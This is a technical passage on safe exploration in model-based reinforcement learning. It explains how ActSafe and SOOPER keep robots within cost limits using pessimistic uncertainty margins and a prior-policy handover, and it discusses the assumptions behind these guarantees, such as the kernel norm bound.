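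In two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, ActSafe incurred no safety cost in ten episodes of exploration. A version that relied on the model's best prediction and OPAX, an exploration method without constraints, were both unsafe, but their final policies earned more reward than ActSafe's.

In a harder cart-and-pole task with rare rewards, the constraint helped. ActSafe had learned enough to solve the task after a million steps of exploration, while OPAX needed 1.25 million. According to As and colleagues, this was because ActSafe had a smaller region to explore. The rover's advantage on Mars came instead from its unconstrained counterpart being stuck.

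### Handing over to a prior policy

ActSafe ignores the task while it expands the safe set, so it may perform very badly during that time. SOOPER, by Wendl and colleagues, pursues the task from the first episode. It relies on a prior policy that keeps the expected cost within the limit d under all dynamics the designer initially considers plausible. This policy may be slow or overcautious.

The learner proposes each action, and the agent carries it out only if

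C + γ^t · Q̄(s, a) < d

Here C is the discounted cost so far in the episode, and t is the number of steps taken. Q̄(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking action a and then following the prior policy. If the proposed action fails the test, the prior policy takes over for the rest of the episode.

Finding the worst plausible dynamics exactly would be intractable. SOOPER instead simulates the future with the model's best prediction and adds a charge of λp · ‖σ(s, a)‖ to the cost of every step, where ‖σ‖ is the overall size of the uncertainty. The proof requires

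λp = c · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n) · β/w

where n is the number of state variables, w is the standard deviation of the noise in the dynamics, and c is at least the largest cost of a single step. For c = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 2 and w = 0.1, λp is 5,940. An uncertainty of only 0.001 then adds almost 6 to the estimated cost of a step that can really cost at most 1, so the prior policy would take over in any but the best-known situations. In one simulated task, Wendl and colleagues varied λp and found that larger values made the agent meet its limit more consistently, while smaller ones led to better performance.

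The table applies the test to the delivery robot with a cost limit of 1, ignoring discounting.

| Situation | Cost so far | Predicted cost from here | Charge for uncertainty | Total | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar corridor | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Learner |
| New corridor | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.1 | Prior policy |
| New corridor, after trips through similar ones | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | Learner |

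Whenever an action passes the test, the robot could switch to the prior policy at the next step and still keep the expected total cost below the limit. It makes that switch if the next proposal fails, so the guarantee covers every episode, however bad the learner's proposals are. SOOPER's cost budget resets each episode, unlike the performance budget in conservative exploration.

As with *DOPE*, the guarantee covers only the expected cost. SOOPER also assumes that someone can reset the agent after each episode, whereas Moldovan and Abbeel's agent must be able to return on its own. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets and limiting the probability of entering particular states as open problems.

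### One objective for the task and exploration

The learner practices in a simulation using the learned model. A simulated episode ends wherever the prior policy would take over in reality, and the learner then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would still collect. It therefore learns to avoid a handover when it can do better by itself. SAILR also ends the learner's episode when the backup policy takes over, but with a penalty.

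For the rest of the simulated episode, the learner maximizes the expected discounted sum of

task reward + λe · ‖σ(s, a)‖

The second term is an exploration bonus whose weight, λe, is the sum of two parts. One part encourages the learner to look for more reward, and the other encourages it to expand the range of behavior that passes the safety test. The same data serve both purposes because they reduce σ, which lowers the test's penalty for uncertainty. The safety test is separate from this objective, so a large bonus can make the learner propose dangerous actions but cannot make the agent carry them out.

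Wendl and colleagues prove that the total regret over N episodes grows no faster than

Γ^(7/2) · √N

apart from constants. Γ is the maximum information gain, which measures how much the agent's observations could at most reveal about the dynamics, and it grows with N. If Γ were constant, the average regret per episode would approach zero. But if Γ grows as fast as N^(1/7), the bound grows in proportion to N and no longer shows that the agent improves. The guarantee is therefore useful only for dynamics that are smooth enough to learn from relatively few observations.

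The proof also assumes that the prior policy is at least as safe as the best permitted policy in every state. Suppose the delivery robot's prior policy is to stop and wait, and the best route leads through a narrow doorway where a stationary robot would block people's way. The test is based on what would happen if the prior policy took over in the doorway, so it may reject the route even when the robot knows its environment perfectly.

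### Simulations and a real race car

Wendl and colleagues trained prior policies under one set of dynamics and continued learning under another. The five simulated tasks included walking robots, a race car and a robot that had to reach goals among obstacles. They compared SOOPER with SAILR, CRPO and a primal-dual method, starting all methods from the same prior policies, with five training runs each. SOOPER kept its average cost within the limit throughout learning in all five tasks. In each task, it performed at least as well as any alternative that also stayed within the limit.

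Further tests show what each part contributes:

- When simulated episodes did not end at a handover, the learner kept proposing costly behavior in the two tasks tested, because it had no feedback about triggering the prior policy.
- When Wendl and colleagues combined the safety test with CRPO as the learning algorithm, the agent stayed safe but learned more slowly and performed worse.
- When they halved the radius of a goal from 0.3 to 0.15, agents that learned the task from scratch failed within 200 episodes. An agent that started from the prior policy but used braking as its fallback stayed safe and learned more slowly than SOOPER.
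- Without an exploration bonus, the agent explored too little in the cart-and-pole task. With a very large one, it explored too much and earned less during training.

The last experiment used a small remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands per second and had to reach a goal behind three tires. Its prior policy came from a simulator. Hitting a tire incurred a cost that depended on the car's kinetic energy, so harder collisions counted for more. In five training runs on the real car, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout and ended up with about twice the prior policy's reward. This is stronger evidence than a simulation can provide, because delays and noise affected the car in ways the designers had not programmed. But the limit applied to average cost, so the car may still have hit tires.

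### Where a safe prior comes from

DOPE, ActSafe and SOOPER all need a safe policy before they can start. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that no policy can be certified safe without structural assumptions about the dynamics.

A designer can train the prior policy in a simulator. For their simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues randomly varied properties such as friction, motor strength and pole length, and raised the cost wherever the same action led to different next states across the variants. This works if the real system's properties lie within the range of variation. To know what range to use, the designer needs measurements of the real system or a good understanding of its physics.

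A prior policy can also be trained on recorded data. In a second experiment with the race car, Wendl and colleagues trained the prior policy on 25,000 recorded steps, about ten minutes of driving, and the car again stayed within its limit while it improved. However, a policy from the simulator drove the car to collect those data, so the experiment still needed a reasonably safe policy at the start.

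For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues gave ActSafe a warm-up of 200,000 steps during which they did not enforce safety. This was 4% of training, but still 200 full episodes. They compare the warm-up to collecting data under supervision. On a physical robot, the supervisor would have to prevent accidents. In another test, they replaced the warm-up with 300,000 steps in a simulator, then changed the motors and floor friction. Without pessimism and the optimizer that keeps each update within the constraint, the agent did not always transfer safely.

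### How wide the margin has to be

Even with a safe prior policy, the agent accepts actions it should reject if the margin β · σ is too narrow. Both theories derive the margin from a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts the result of an action from the results of similar ones. The designer chooses a kernel, which is a formula for how similar two situations are, and a number B that limits how complicated the true dynamics can be. B is an upper bound on the norm of the dynamics in the kernel's function space (RKHS).

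In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the width of the margin is

β = B + √(2(Γ + 1 + ln(n/p)))

where p is the permitted probability that the margin is wrong. With Γ = 10, n = 4 and p = 0.01, β is 6.8 if B = 1 and 15.8 if B = 10. A designer who assumes 1 when the right value is 10 therefore uses a margin less than half as wide as the proof requires.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from safe Bayesian optimization, where an algorithm such as SafeOpt tunes a few settings of a machine by testing only values it predicts to be safe. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) finds that setting the bound B too small can easily lead to safety violations, while setting it too large can stop exploration altogether. It also argues that reasonable prior knowledge does not yield a valid B in practical cases. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications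 for control* (2025) concludes that designers cannot currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice as long as safety depends on such a bound. It adds that many implementations replace the theoretical margin with a rule of thumb, which removes the safety guarantee.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) offers a partial answer. Its algorithm estimates the norm from data, overestimating it by design, and has a proof of safety. But it tunes settings rather than controlling a robot step by step.

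For large problems, ActSafe and SOOPER use several neural networks and take their disagreement as σ. Wendl and colleagues found this reliable in their experiments, but the proofs apply only if the resulting margins are correct. Networks trained on the same data may also agree on a wrong prediction for a situation missing from that data.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* tries to bring theory and practice closer together. It draws M random models of the dynamics and requires the policy to meet a tightened limit in each. With enough models, at least one is very probably close to the true dynamics. For a system with four state variables, its formula requires at least 14,000 models for 99% confidence if B = 2, and at least 300 million if B = 3. The agents in its experiments stayed safe with far fewer models, so the proof does not explain their safety.

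### When no plausible model is true

The dynamics may also lie outside the model class. The theory behind SOOPER assumes that a small change in state or action changes the result only a little. A wheel that suddenly loses its grip violates this assumption. So does a person who steps out of a doorway, unless the robot's state includes that person's position.

More data may not help, because in a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, σ depends on which states and actions the agent has tried but not on what happened when it tried them. If the delivery robot visits a corridor many times, its uncertainty there falls, even if its predictions keep turning out wrong. The margin then shrinks around a wrong model, and the safety test becomes easier to pass.

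The idealized algorithms keep only the set of dynamics that have been plausible in every episode so far. If that set became empty, the designer would know that an assumption had failed. The practical version of ActSafe does not track the set, so it lacks this warning sign.

SOOPER stayed within its cost limit in all five tasks despite a moderate violation of one of its assumptions. Wendl and colleagues added random errors of up to 0.25 to actions that ranged from −1 to 1, although the theory assumes a different kind of noise and the prior policies had been trained without any. They attribute the result to the prior policies being cautious enough to remain safe under the disturbance.

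A designer could add an alarm that switches to the prior policy whenever the observed results fall outside the margin. But if the prior policy was judged safe using the same faulty models, switching to it may not make the robot safe.
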